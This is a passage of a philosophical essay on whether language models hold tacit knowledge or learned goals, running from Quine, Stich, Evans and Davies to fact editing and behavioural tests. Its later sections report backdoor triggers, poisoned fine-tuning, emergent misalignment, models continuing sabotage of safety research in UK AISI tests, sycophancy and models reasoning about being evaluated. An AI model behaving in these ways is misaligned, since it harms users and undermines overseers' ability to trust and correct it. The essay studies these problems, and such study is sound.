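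Schwartz and Drayson's *Intellectualism and the argument from cognitive science* describes intellectualists as holding that whenever someone knows how to ride a bicycle, there is a proposition that they know. An intellectualist would have to say either that CHESS lacks know-how or that it knows a proposition it can never use as a premise.

Much of this dispute is about the word "knowledge". Even if we say that CHESS has procedural knowledge of its rule, it still can't reason about the rule or report it.

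### Program and data in a neural network

Fodor's defenders answer Dennett in much the same way as Cummins does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their standard reply is that a system must explicitly represent its data but need not represent every rule it uses to manipulate them. It could not represent every rule, because some have to be wired in. Both arguments depend on a distinction between program and data. In a chess program, an engineer can point to the instruction and to the record of the board.

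The distinction is harder to draw in a neural network, because the weights act as both a program and a database. They determine what a language model does with its input, and they also store facts it has learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The basic design of a transformer does not reserve some weights for rules and others for facts.

Chandler says that philosophers generally don't want to count connection weights as explicit representations, because the system cannot judge whether the information in them is true or use it in further reasoning. This is only partly right for language models. A model can recall that Paris is the capital of France and reason from it, even though the fact was only in its weights until someone asked. So we can know that a goal is in the weights without knowing whether the model can recall it and reason from it, like the fact about Paris, or only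 follows it, like CHESS's rule.

Designers can build the distinction into a network. In the 1980s, Touretzky and Hinton built networks that apply explicit if–then rules. One had about 7,000 units, each of which could be on or off. The rules were in the pattern of connections between units, and the working memory was in the units' states. In other work, they discuss a person who learned the rule "i before e except after c" by being told it. The person is aware of applying the rule and can't apply many such rules at once.

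*Connectionism, Rule Following, and Symbolic Manipulation* argues that people sometimes form explicit representations of rules very quickly, whereas a network needs long training to embody a rule in its wiring. A language model can acquire a rule in either way. If a user types "choose the cheapest home", the rule is in the model's input, and the model can quote it. Fine-tuning can lead the model to make the same choices even if no prompt or training answer has ever stated the rule.

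It is also unclear whether networks execute rules at all. *Connectionist Computation* (2007) argues that they compute without executing programs. If so, saying that a network executes a rule may only mean that something inside it makes its behaviour conform to the rule, and many rules can describe the same behaviour. W. V. Quine distinguished rules that merely fit behaviour from rules that guide it. With CHESS, we can find out which rule guides the play by reading the program.

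These difficulties affect Cummins's test for belief less than the rest of his argument. The test concerns what a system can do with some content, so researchers can apply it to a network without first deciding which weights are program and which are data.

### Four versions of the cheapest-home model

The cheapest-home model could work in any of the ways that Cummins describes. All of them could produce the same choices on the training examples, but they would produce different choices when the listings changed.

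The model might build its goal as it reads. Suppose fine-tuning taught it to find whichever figure comes first in each listing and aim for the lowest value. If prices always came first, the model would build the goal "lowest price", and researchers might find that goal in its activations. If someone put commuting times first instead, the model would choose the home with the shortest commute.

The goal might instead be control-implicit. A transformer sends every input through its layers in the same order, so the nearest thing to CHESS's order of pieces is the order in which the model writes out its reasoning. The model might consider the homes from cheapest to most expensive and choose the first one that seems good enough. If nearly every home in the training data was good enough, it would nearly always choose the cheapest. But it would skip the cheapest home if that home had no roof, and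 it would spend more if the user asked for higher standards.

A domain-implicit version might choose the smallest home, which works in a market where the smallest home is always the cheapest. In another market, the same rule would choose an expensive city studio over a cheap farmhouse. Whether this model has the learned goal of choosing the cheapest home depends on which markets we consider. Shenoy and colleagues drew the numbers in their problems at random, so this shortcut would often have failed in training. A shortcut is more likely to last through training if it relies on something that never varied, such as every price being in dollars.

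Or the model might follow the rule without any inner state that represents "choose the cheapest". It would still choose the cheapest home even if commuting times came first, if that home had no roof, or if the smallest home was the most expensive.

This model would fail the test with the unpaid tax bill because its rule covers only the listed prices. A model whose weights added up all the costs before comparing the homes would pass, but it still might not represent any aim. New listings can therefore expose a model that relies on the order of the figures or on the local market. If a model finds the cheapest home under all these conditions, new listings are much less useful for telling whether it represents that aim or only follows a rule that achieves it.

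## When a disposition counts as tacit knowledge

Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that people can speak a language because they tacitly know its grammar, although hardly anyone can state the rules. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) asked what makes one set of rules the set that speakers follow, if a different set allows exactly the same sentences.

### Rules that fit and rules that guide

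Quine imagines two grammars of English that allow exactly the same sentences, an old-fashioned one that draws on Latin and a streamlined one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the old grammar, boys at another learn it from Jespersen's, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* the speech of all the boys, since both describe it correctly, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it. Quine says a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it, so he thinks neither grammar guides native speakers.

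Chomsky needs a category between fitting and guiding, for rules that speakers follow without being able to state them. Quine complains that nobody had said what would count as evidence for such rules. The sentences people accept can't favour one of two grammars that allow exactly the same sentences. Simplicity doesn't help either, because if every rival to the simplest grammar is hopelessly complicated, linguists can adopt the simplest one, as they always did, without adding that speakers have it in mind.

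Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, while another divides it into A and BC. If a linguist asks a speaker which division is right, the speaker may well give a firm answer. But the linguist can't tell what that answer is evidence of until they have worked out what would make either division right. Asking a model which rule it follows raises the same difficulty.

Quine left open whether the problem has a solution, but he said that any difference between the grammars must show up somewhere in what speakers are disposed to do, perhaps in the inferences or rewordings they accept. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered Quine's arguments, but disagrees with it. Quine's demand seems fair whoever is right about grammar. Someone who claims that a model tacitly follows "choose the cheapest home", and not some other rule that would have led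 to the same choices, should be able to say what difference it makes.

### Information that a person cannot use freely

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) calls a psychological state "subdoxastic" if it helps to cause beliefs but is not itself a belief. Chomsky's theory seems to need states of this kind. For instance, people with no training in grammar can tell that a new sentence is ungrammatical, but they can't say how they know. Stich supposes that stored information about grammar is responsible.

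Another of his examples comes from Julesz's experiments on depth perception. Each of the viewer's eyes saw a copy of the same random pattern of black and white dots on a 100-by-100 grid. When Julesz moved a patch of dots sideways in one copy, the patch seemed to be in front of the rest or behind it. The viewer's visual system must have measured the shift, but the viewer could report only that some dots looked nearer than others.

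Stich thinks that two features separate beliefs from states such as a stored rule of grammar. People can normally become conscious of their beliefs and report them when asked. They can also combine a belief with almost any other belief to reach new conclusions. Suppose you believe that if a certain rule belongs to English grammar, then Chomsky is badly mistaken, and your language system does store that rule. The stored rule will not lead you to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. A linguist who believed, even wrongly, that the rule belongs to English grammar would probably draw that conclusion.

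Cummins used a similar test when he denied that a chess program believes the rules it executes. But Stich's subdoxastic states have content. The state in Julesz's viewers carries information about how far the dots have moved, and the visual system uses it. Stich therefore gives reason to think that a system can represent something it can neither report nor use in general reasoning. He doesn't show that a rule can steer behaviour when nothing represents it. He assumes that speakers store rules of grammar, and in a footnote he says he suspects they don't.

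Stich also discusses an experiment in which Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a girl, one of which he had retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but couldn't say why. Some might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them. Stich thinks such a question would have led them to form a new belief, whereas asking someone for their mother's maiden name brings back a belief they already had. A correct answer to a leading question is therefore weak evidence that a person or model had the answer available beforehand.

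Someone can also have one of the two features that Stich relies on without the other. A later discussion with the same title, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who would say that a principle of grammar is true if asked, but who still fails to draw the conclusion about Chomsky. Similarly, a language model might have learned to answer "I choose the cheapest home" when asked about its habits, but be unable to use that sentence to predict its choice from a new set of listings.

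### Evans's answer to Quine

The philosopher Gareth Evans answered Quine in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981). He considered a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make 100 sentences. One theory of the language has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. Another has an axiom for each of the 20 words and a principle for combining them. The two theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so they fit the same speakers.

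Suppose Ann has memorised the 100 sentences one at a time from a phrasebook, while Bea has learned the 20 words. They understand the same sentences, but if Bea has a stroke and loses her grasp of one name, she will no longer understand any of the ten sentences that contain it. Ann could lose any one of those sentences and keep the other nine. And if Bea learns a new name from a single sentence, she can understand it with the other nine predicates, whereas Ann has to memorise nine more sentences.

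For Evans, to say that someone has a disposition is to say that they regularly behave in a certain way and that some state of theirs explains the regularity. Ann has 100 such states. Bea has 20, and each helps to explain her understanding of ten sentences. On the resulting view, as Wright (1986) describes it, the axioms of a theory of meaning describe the speaker's dispositions, and a satisfactory theory must respect the causal structure of the physical states behind those dispositions.

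This seems a good answer to Quine. Anyone can check which sentences a speaker understands after a stroke, so the theories differ about what speakers would do in observable circumstances. Quine was thinking of how people respond to questions, but he gave no reason to exclude evidence about how they would respond with part of the brain missing.

Evans agreed with Stich that tacit knowledge is not belief. A person who believes that a food is poisonous can avoid it, warn a friend about it or feed it to an enemy. A rat that once got ill from the food just avoids it. Evans thought that a speaker's tacit knowledge of an axiom is more like the rat's state, because the speaker uses it only to understand sentences.

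### Davies's three conditions

Martin Davies developed Evans's idea and in 1990 applied it to neural networks. He wanted a kind of knowledge between two extremes. A system with an explicit rule retrieves it from storage and applies it. A system that merely conforms to a rule behaves as the rule describes, whatever the reason. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets out the three conditions that Davies thought a network must meet to have tacit knowledge of a rule:

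- **Semantic description.** The network's inputs and outputs must stand for something, as the words in a list of homes do.
- **Causal systematicity.** When several pairs of inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one component must be responsible for all of them. The rest of this discussion calls that component a common causal factor.
- **Syntactic structure.** The inputs that fall under the pattern must have some physical property in common, and this property must be what engages the component.

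A vending machine accepts one-euro coins because they are worth one euro, but its levers respond to their size and weight. The coins' value corresponds to the meaning of the inputs, and their size and weight correspond to the syntactic property, which here has nothing to do with grammar.

These conditions do not require the common causal factor to represent anything. Budding, following Davies, says that the factor may have a meaning that people could describe, but doesn't need one. So on Davies's account, a network can have tacit knowledge of a rule that nothing inside it represents.

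### Two networks with the same six answers

Here is a small example of how the causal condition works. Two networks choose between a home on Oak Street and a home on Elm Street. For simplicity, suppose they can receive only these six prompts.

| Prompt | Oak Street | Elm Street | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $300,000 | Oak |
| 2 | $450,000 | $350,000 | Elm |
| 3 | $280,000 | $320,000 | Oak |
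| 4 | $500,000 | $410,000 | Elm |
| 5 | $150,000 | $240,000 | Oak |
| 6 | $390,000 | $260,000 | Elm |

The *storing network* has six units, u₁ to u₆. Each unit takes the value 1 when the network receives its own prompt and 0 otherwise. The output is

s = u₁ − u₂ + u₃ − u₄ + u₅ − u₆

and the network answers "Oak" if s is positive and "Elm" if s is negative. The *comparing network* has one unit, d, which subtracts the Oak price from the Elm price:

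s = d = (Elm price) − (Oak price)

Its output works in the same way. On prompt 3, for instance, the storing network outputs 1 because of u₃, and the comparing network outputs $320,000 − $280,000 = $40,000, so both answer "Oak". They also agree on the other five prompts, so we can't tell them apart by their answers to any prompt.

We can disable a unit by fixing its value at zero. If we disable u₃, the storing network gives no answer to prompt 3 but answers the other five as before. If we disable d, the comparing network gives no answer to any of the six. If we instead reverse the sign of these units, the storing network gets one answer wrong, while the comparing network chooses the more expensive home every time. The unit d is a common causal factor for the six choices, and the storing network has no such unit.

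Both networks send every answer through the same output, so disabling it would destroy all six answers in the storing network too. That wouldn't show that the storing network has tacit knowledge of a rule about price, so Budding adds that a common causal factor must not be involved in other kinds of answers. Suppose each network also uses this output to answer which home has more bedrooms. Disabling the output would destroy the answers about bedrooms along with the choices, but disabling d would destroy only the choices.

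Disabling d also doesn't show which rule it corresponds to. "Choose Oak if it costs less than $300,000" gives the same six answers as "choose the cheapest". A network could follow the $300,000 rule with a single unit that subtracts the Oak price from $300,000, and disabling that unit would also remove all six answers. Quine's problem therefore applies to the disabling test as well as to the answers. To solve it, a researcher has to find out what the unit responds to. On prompts 1 and 3, for example, d has the values $100,000 and $40,000, which match the price differences between the two homes. A unit that subtracts the Oak price from $300,000 would have the values $100,000 and $20,000.

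Even in the comparing network, no unit stands for "choose the cheapest". The unit d carries only the difference in price, and the positive connection from d to the output makes the network buy the cheapest option. This is a clear case of a rule that has a single inner cause but is not represented in the network.

The difference between the networks would matter to anyone trying to remove the rule. One change to the comparing network alters every choice, but correcting the storing network on prompts 1 to 5 would leave its answer to prompt 6 unchanged.

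### Whether language models qualify

Davies doubted that neural networks have tacit knowledge, because he thought they fail the condition of syntactic structure. Many networks represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern changes with context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". If no feature is common to all the inputs about coffee, there may be nothing to send them through the same component.

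Budding replies that Davies asked for too much. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Budding argues that this similarity is enough for the model to recognise inputs with similar meanings and process them in similar ways, even if they have no property exactly in common.

The concession in this reply is partly unnecessary, because prompts that use the same word do share a property of the kind Davies wanted. A transformer first looks up each token in a fixed table, so "coffee" gets the same list of numbers in every sentence. Some designs then add information about the token's position, but the context changes the numbers only in later layers. Paraphrases that use different words may not share such a property.

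The reply also gives too little weight to the difference between being close in meaning and falling under one rule. Words such as "cheap" and "expensive" tend to have similar embeddings because they occur in similar sentences, but a model that buys the cheapest home has to treat them in opposite ways. So the closeness of two inputs doesn't show that one component handles both. Budding accepts that it is difficult to confirm whether the processing is the same, and relies on experiments that change a model's internals.

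Those experiments matter more than the argument about embeddings. Davies used the condition of syntactic structure to argue that networks could not be causally systematic. Finding a common causal factor in a language model would show that his argument fails somewhere, even if researchers couldn't say which property of the inputs engages that factor.

### Editing a fact

Budding's main evidence comes from a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues of GPT-J, an early language model. The researchers wanted to know where the model stored facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted the model's activations until it no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Then they restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Activations in the MLP steps of the middle layers were especially important.

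Meng and colleagues suggested that these MLP steps work like a table of keys and values. The key k is a list of numbers that the model computes when it reads "Eiffel Tower", and a weight matrix W turns it into a value v = Wk that carries facts about the tower. To move the tower to Rome, the researchers chose a new value v\* that would make the model answer "Rome", and changed the matrix so that the tower's key k\* would produce it:

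W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)wᵀ / (wᵀk\*)

Multiplying W′ by k\* gives v\*. For any other key k, the output changes in proportion to wᵀk, and the method sets w so that wᵀk is small for most other subjects. The edit has rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter.

The edits mostly had the effects one would expect from changing a common causal factor. The new answer carried over to paraphrases of the original prompt, and facts about other subjects mostly stayed the same. Chalmers adds that the edited model would advise someone who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome. In the storing network, by contrast, changing one unit would not have affected a paraphrase with its own unit. Budding concludes that the evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge is convincing but preliminary.

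But some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases, and others affected unrelated facts. Some may have missed the common causal factor, or such factors may overlap in networks where the same units take part in many processes. Chalmers reports that the edits also seem to work in only one direction. After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" still does not lead to "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit changed something narrower than the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

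Peter Hase and colleagues found a more serious problem when they repeated the experiments in 2023. Edits elsewhere worked about as well as edits where the fact seemed to be. Budding suggests that a fact may be spread over several layers, or that different layers may do the same job. If a model has two copies of a component, disabling one may have no effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that no common causal factor exists.

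Another, simpler explanation is that the edit overrode the model's old answer. Meng and colleagues wrote a new answer into the model rather than disabling the component behind the old one. If someone added a unit to the storing network that pushed the output strongly towards "Elm" on every prompt, all the answers would be "Elm", even though the network never had a common causal factor for them. Similarly, an edit could override the model's answer about the Eiffel Tower at any point on the way to the output, wherever the original fact was stored. The study is therefore weaker evidence for a common causal factor than Budding suggests.

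It is also a study of facts, which differ from rules of conduct in what the model can use as a key. Every prompt about the Eiffel Tower mentions the tower, so the model can use that mention. The listings given to the cheapest-home model may have no street, price or wording in common. They share a relation, that one home costs less than the others, and the model has to compute it before any component can respond to it.

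For the cheapest-home model, Davies's test requires some part of the LoRA adapter, or something the adapter acts on, whose removal would end the preference for every kind of listing while leaving the model able to compare prices when a user asks it to. Removing the whole adapter would also stop the model favouring cheap homes everywhere, but this would not show that such a part exists, because the adapter contains everything that fine-tuning added. It would be like switching off all six units of the storing network at once.

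### What other theories count as having a goal

Applied to learned goals, Davies's account fairly clearly implies that a network can have tacit knowledge of a rule it neither represents nor reports, provided that a single component causes all the behaviour the rule describes. Other theories differ on whether such a component is necessary and whether it is sufficient.

Chalmers calls the standing attitudes in a model's weights dispositional and the active ones in its activations occurrent. He says a dispositional attitude can become active. When nobody has mentioned homes, the cheapest-home model's goal can exist only in its weights. If a state with the content "choose the cheapest" appears in its activations whenever it reads listings, the goal is much like a person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, which becomes active when someone asks about it. The case is difficult if no such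 state ever appears.

Researchers labelled a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations "sycophancy" because it is active when the model flatters people. Chalmers, discussing this feature, points out that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. Sycophancy could be a trait or a behavioural disposition, and showing that the model aims to be sycophantic would take further evidence. The same may be true of buying cheap homes.

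But Chalmers also favours a broad sense of "goal" that does not require a mind, in which even a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. The example leaves it unclear whether a goal needs a representation. A thermostat's dial represents the target temperature, and turning the dial changes the target. An electric kettle that switches itself off when the water boils has no dial, and its target depends on how the manufacturer built the switch. If the kettle also has a goal, then a goal does not need a representation. If only the thermostat has a goal, the cheapest-home model needs something like a dial to have one too.

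*AI Wellbeing* quotes the dispositionalist philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that wanting something is a tendency to do what would achieve it if one's beliefs were true. Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour makes sense as that of a rational agent who has them. Neither view requires any particular inner structure, so on either view, a model could want the cheapest home without representing that goal or being able to report it.

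Anyone who holds these views has to treat the storing network and the comparing network alike, because the two behave the same way. This causes little trouble with six prompts. Dennett thinks we should credit a system with beliefs and desires only when doing so explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would, and a list of six answers explains the storing network well. But if a storing network had a separate unit for each of a billion prompts, "It wants the cheapest home" would be far more useful than the list, and an interpretationist would have reason to accept it. Davies would still deny that the network has tacit knowledge of the rule, because each answer has its own cause.

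Some dispositionalists require more. Eric Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have conscious experiences among those that make up a belief. If the cheapest-home model cannot have experiences, it is at best a borderline believer on his view. Some philosophers also hold that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have come about. On that view, a model that felt nothing would have no desires, however consistently it chose cheap homes.

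Schwitzgebel says that most philosophers of mind are probably representationalists about belief. A representationalist who takes the same view of desire would say that neither toy network wants the cheapest home. The comparing network represents a difference in price, but nothing in it both has the content "choose the cheapest" and functions as an aim. On this view, a goal that the system does not represent is just a disposition, and Davies's common causal factor gives that disposition a single cause but does not make it a goal.

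All these theories, apart from those that require conscious experience, can agree about a system that keeps its goals in writing. *AI Wellbeing* describes software agents that live in a simulated town, each with a text file that a language model uses to plan the agent's day. One agent's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent then invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. This agent represents the goal explicitly, uses it in planning, and behaves in a way that fits it. The theories disagree about the cheapest-home model because nobody gave it such a file.

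In *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), the philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith distinguish knowledge that is *in* a system from knowledge that is available *to* it. Karmiloff-Smith had asked children to draw a house that doesn't exist. Younger children, who could easily draw an ordinary house, mostly changed the size or shape of its parts or left some out. Older children could give the house wings. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith think the younger children's knowledge of how to draw a house was contained in a routine they could carry out but not easily take apart. In their view, the mind later "redescribes" such knowledge in a form other routines can use, and eventually in a form the child can put into words.

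On this account, a goal can be in a model without being available to the model, and it may become available by degrees. For example, a model might be able to use its rule in planning before it could state it. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that the neural networks of their time lacked a further process for redescribing what they learned, so their knowledge stayed tied to the task. Language models may not have this limitation, since the GPT-4o model that Plunkett and colleagues trained only on choices could partly report how it made them.

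## What behavioural tests can establish about a learned goal

All the accounts of goals above start from a disposition, which testers usually look for by giving the model inputs and recording what it does. They can vary the inputs to find out which conditions produce the behaviour and how far it extends beyond the training examples.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an openly available language model, to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a rare marker. They used 500 examples, of which 150 had the marker and a French answer. They then gave the model new prompts with and without the marker, used language-detection software to score each answer between 0 (not French) and 1 (French), and subtracted one average from the other:

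strength of the disposition = average score with the marker − average score without it

The score was 0.00 after 10 training steps, 0.26 after 100 and 0.96 after 160. A model that answered every prompt in French would score 0, so a score near 1 means that the model has the disposition and that the marker triggers it.

A goal needs a different measure, because it concerns an outcome that an agent may reach in many ways. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines one proposed by MacDermott and colleagues. Under this measure, an agent is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming that it pursues the goal as well as possible. A mouse that wanders at random through a maze gets the lowest score for pursuing the cheese, and one that always makes the single best move gets the highest.

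Such a test is informative only where pursuing the goal would change what the agent does. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine the same maze with no cheese in it. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse with no interest in cheese looks just like one that craves it. Ability matters too, since a mouse with no sense of smell may want the cheese and never find it. Everitt and colleagues therefore first estimate an agent's abilities, then compare its behaviour with the best it could do with them.

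### An agent trained to reach a coin

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The agent got a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. This became a standard example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend.

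In the original training levels, getting the coin and going to the right-hand end required the same moves and earned the same reward, so watching the agent play any number of those levels could not have shown which goal it had. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere in a few percent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often.

The experiment gives better evidence of what the agent was not pursuing than of what it was. "Reach the end wall" and "keep moving right" both fit its behaviour, and separating them would require another kind of level. Rajcic and Søgaard think more than one goal will always fit. A player trying to win a tennis match might be trying to win by a certain margin, and a mouse that runs to the cheese might want that particular piece or any food at all. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong,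 because moving the coin did provide evidence against one specific hypothesis about the agent. But they are right that testers can only compare the goals they have thought of.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot distinguish

Some differences never show up in an agent's choices, however the testers change the level. Suppose training favours the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest total reward, where a reward that comes t steps later counts for γᵗ times its value and γ is between 0 and 1. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that designers can alter the rewards in a certain way without changing which policy is best. They can choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

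γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. This is called reward shaping, and designers use it to make learning faster.

For example, let γ be 0.9. At the start, an agent can either take a gem at once for a reward of 8, or climb onto a ledge for no reward and take a coin on the next step for a reward of 10. Either prize ends the game. Let Φ be 4 at the start, −10 on the ledge and 0 when the game is over.

| Route | Original rewards | Original total | Shaped rewards | Shaped total |
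|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gem | 8 | 8 | 8 + 0 − 4 = 4 | 4 |
| Ledge, then coin | 0, then 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 − 9 − 4 = −13, then 10 + 0 + 10 = 20 | −13 + 0.9 × 20 = 5 |

Climbing onto the ledge now reduces the agent's reward by 13, but the coin is still worth 1 more than the gem. Arriving on the ledge adds 0.9 × (−10) = −9, and leaving it a step later adds 10, which is worth 9 after discounting, so the two cancel out. This leaves only the −4 for leaving the start, which applies to both routes.

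Someone who watched a perfectly trained agent take the coin could not tell which set of rewards had trained it. Changing the level would not help, because the proof holds however the states are connected. (An agent that is still learning may behave differently under the two sets.) It seems reasonable to say both sets express the same goal, since they rank the agent's options the same way. Agents trained on the two sets could still differ internally. If each had learned to estimate future reward, one would value the ledge at 10 and the other at 20, but they would make the same choices.

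### Building a test that separates two goals

If two candidate goals can lead to different choices, a tester can look for a situation where they do. Suppose a model was trained to choose the cheapest home, using only dollar prices. The tester could offer it one home listed at ¥30,000,000 and another at $300,000. At 150 yen to the dollar, the first home costs $200,000. A model whose goal is the lowest price should choose the yen listing, while a model whose goal is the smallest number should choose the dollar listing.

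The tester also has to rule out other explanations:

- The model may be unable to convert yen. The tester can ask it directly which home costs less. If it gets this wrong, its choice of the dollar home says little about its goal.
- The model may favour anything priced in yen. The tester can raise the first home's price to ¥60,000,000, or $400,000. Both candidate goals now favour the dollar home, so a model that still picks the yen home is following some other rule.
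- The new listings may be unusual in some way that has nothing to do with currency. The tester can give both prices in dollars and leave everything else as it was. A model that no longer picks the cheaper home must be reacting to something else in the listings.

The last check matters because fine-tuning often ties a behaviour to incidental patterns in the training prompts. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports that researchers can misread how far a behaviour generalises if they don't control for differences between training and test prompts. A model might fail to choose the cheapest home in a test only because the listings were laid out differently than in training.

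If a model follows its rule 90% of the time, whichever rule it is, then each choice of the yen home in the first listing multiplies the odds of "lowest price" over "smallest number" by nine. Three such choices on independent listings multiply the odds by 729. These odds compare only two rules, though, and "largest number" would predict the same three choices. The second listing would show whether the model follows that rule instead.

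### Behaviours that appear rarely

A tester can design a good test and still miss a behaviour that seldom occurs. If it appears on a fraction p of prompts, the chance that it never appears in n random tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model shows a behaviour on one prompt in a thousand, a tester who tries a thousand prompts has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of never seeing it. The same behaviour would appear about a thousand times in a million conversations. Getting the chance of a miss below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, or about three million if the behaviour appears once in a million prompts.

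The calculation assumes that the tester recognises the behaviour whenever it occurs. If the tester notices only half of the instances, the effective p is 0.0005, and the chance of missing the behaviour in a thousand tests is 61%.

It also assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones the model will receive in use. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the marker that makes Kutsyk and Zieliński's model switch to French, so testing more of them would hardly help. But anyone who knew the marker could trigger the behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński conclude that no fixed set of tests can reliably uncover such behaviours.

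Testers can do better if they have read the training data and choose prompts on topics likely to elicit the behaviour. In another of Kutsyk and Zieliński's experiments, the training data consisted of recipes, and the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient. After training, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 8.8% of broader questions with a marine theme and 2.9% of the others.

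The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, runs simulations in which a model works as a research assistant at an AI company and has chances to sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). In tests of newer models, UK AISI found none that began sabotage unprompted. When the testers started a model off in the middle of a sabotage attempt, Claude Mythos Preview continued 7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 continued 4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. This is evidence of a disposition to continue sabotage under those conditions. It may not be evidence of a goal that sabotage serves, because a model might simply tend to continue whatever it is already doing.

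### When the behaviour goes beyond the training data

The training data can also mislead testers, because a model may learn much more than the examples contain. Kutsyk and Zieliński reproduced an earlier experiment in which every training prompt asked for a place related to a number, and every answer was a former German city under its German name, such as Danzig or Königsberg. Nothing in the data was nationalist, but after training, the model brought up German nationalism and the history of the German Empire and the Nazi period in answers to quite different questions.

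To measure this, Kutsyk and Zieliński sampled five answers to each of ten broad prompts and searched them for words in five categories, giving the most weight to Nazi references and less to old place names and fragments of German. The measure is crude because an answer that mentioned Danzig would add to the score even if it was not nationalist, and a keyword search can't distinguish endorsing a regime from mentioning it. They used the scores only to compare versions of the model.

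Kutsyk and Zieliński trained their false-trivia model to give confident wrong answers to trivia questions, for instance that the capital of Latvia is Paris. They report that it then gave false or made-up answers to direct questions of any kind, but only under certain system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation). They also asked the model broad questions and had another language model judge how well aligned the answers were. The judge rated 0.7% of the answers as misaligned without a system prompt, and 24.7% with the system prompt from training.

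That system prompt was an "inoculation" prompt, which usually asks for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model learns to show it only when asked. Some of the 24.7% may therefore come from the instruction itself. Testing the same prompt on the model from before fine-tuning would show how much. Locke's opponents faced the same difficulty, because the conditions that were supposed to reveal a principle may have put it there.

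Other researchers have found the same pattern without such a prompt. Betley, Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to insert security flaws into code without telling the user, and the model became misaligned in conversations unrelated to programming. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained models on 200 dry economics questions with left-leaning or right-leaning answers. The models then expressed left-wing or right-wing views on subjects far from economics. Training on answers to music questions, such as answers favouring country music, had a similar effect.

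The rule "be a German nationalist" fits the data about cities, in Quine's sense, since a German nationalist might well say "Danzig". But "answer questions about numbers with former German cities" also fits, as do countless other rules. If fitting the data is enough for a rule to be in it, then all of these rules are in the data, and Locke's complaint that such a claim singles nothing out applies again.

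What the model learned also depended on things outside the data. When Kutsyk and Zieliński trained on the same city names with a smaller LoRA adapter (rank 16 instead of 64, with some other settings changed), the best version scored about half as high and produced no Nazi references. The model's earlier training must also have mattered, because a model that had never read German history could not have connected Danzig with the Third Reich. Small changes to the examples can matter too. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code did not make the model broadly misaligned if the user in the examples asked for the code for a computer security class.

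The rule is therefore better attributed to the data, the starting weights and the training method together. Someone who reads only the training examples may fail to predict the rule, and needs to test the model on subjects the examples don't cover.

Even then, the model may not have acquired a goal. A model that mentions Bismarck too often may only have become more likely to talk about German things. If it aimed to promote nationalism, we would expect it to adapt its arguments to its audience, and perhaps to keep quiet when speaking up would put people off. We can't distinguish these possibilities by counting German references.

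### Models that suspect a test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in use, which has become harder to defend. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

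A model can wonder whether it is being tested and still act as it would have otherwise, so the more relevant figure is how often awareness of a test is connected to a concrete choice the model makes. Anthropic's researchers used interpretability tools to examine transcripts of automated audits, and found such a connection in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and in 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

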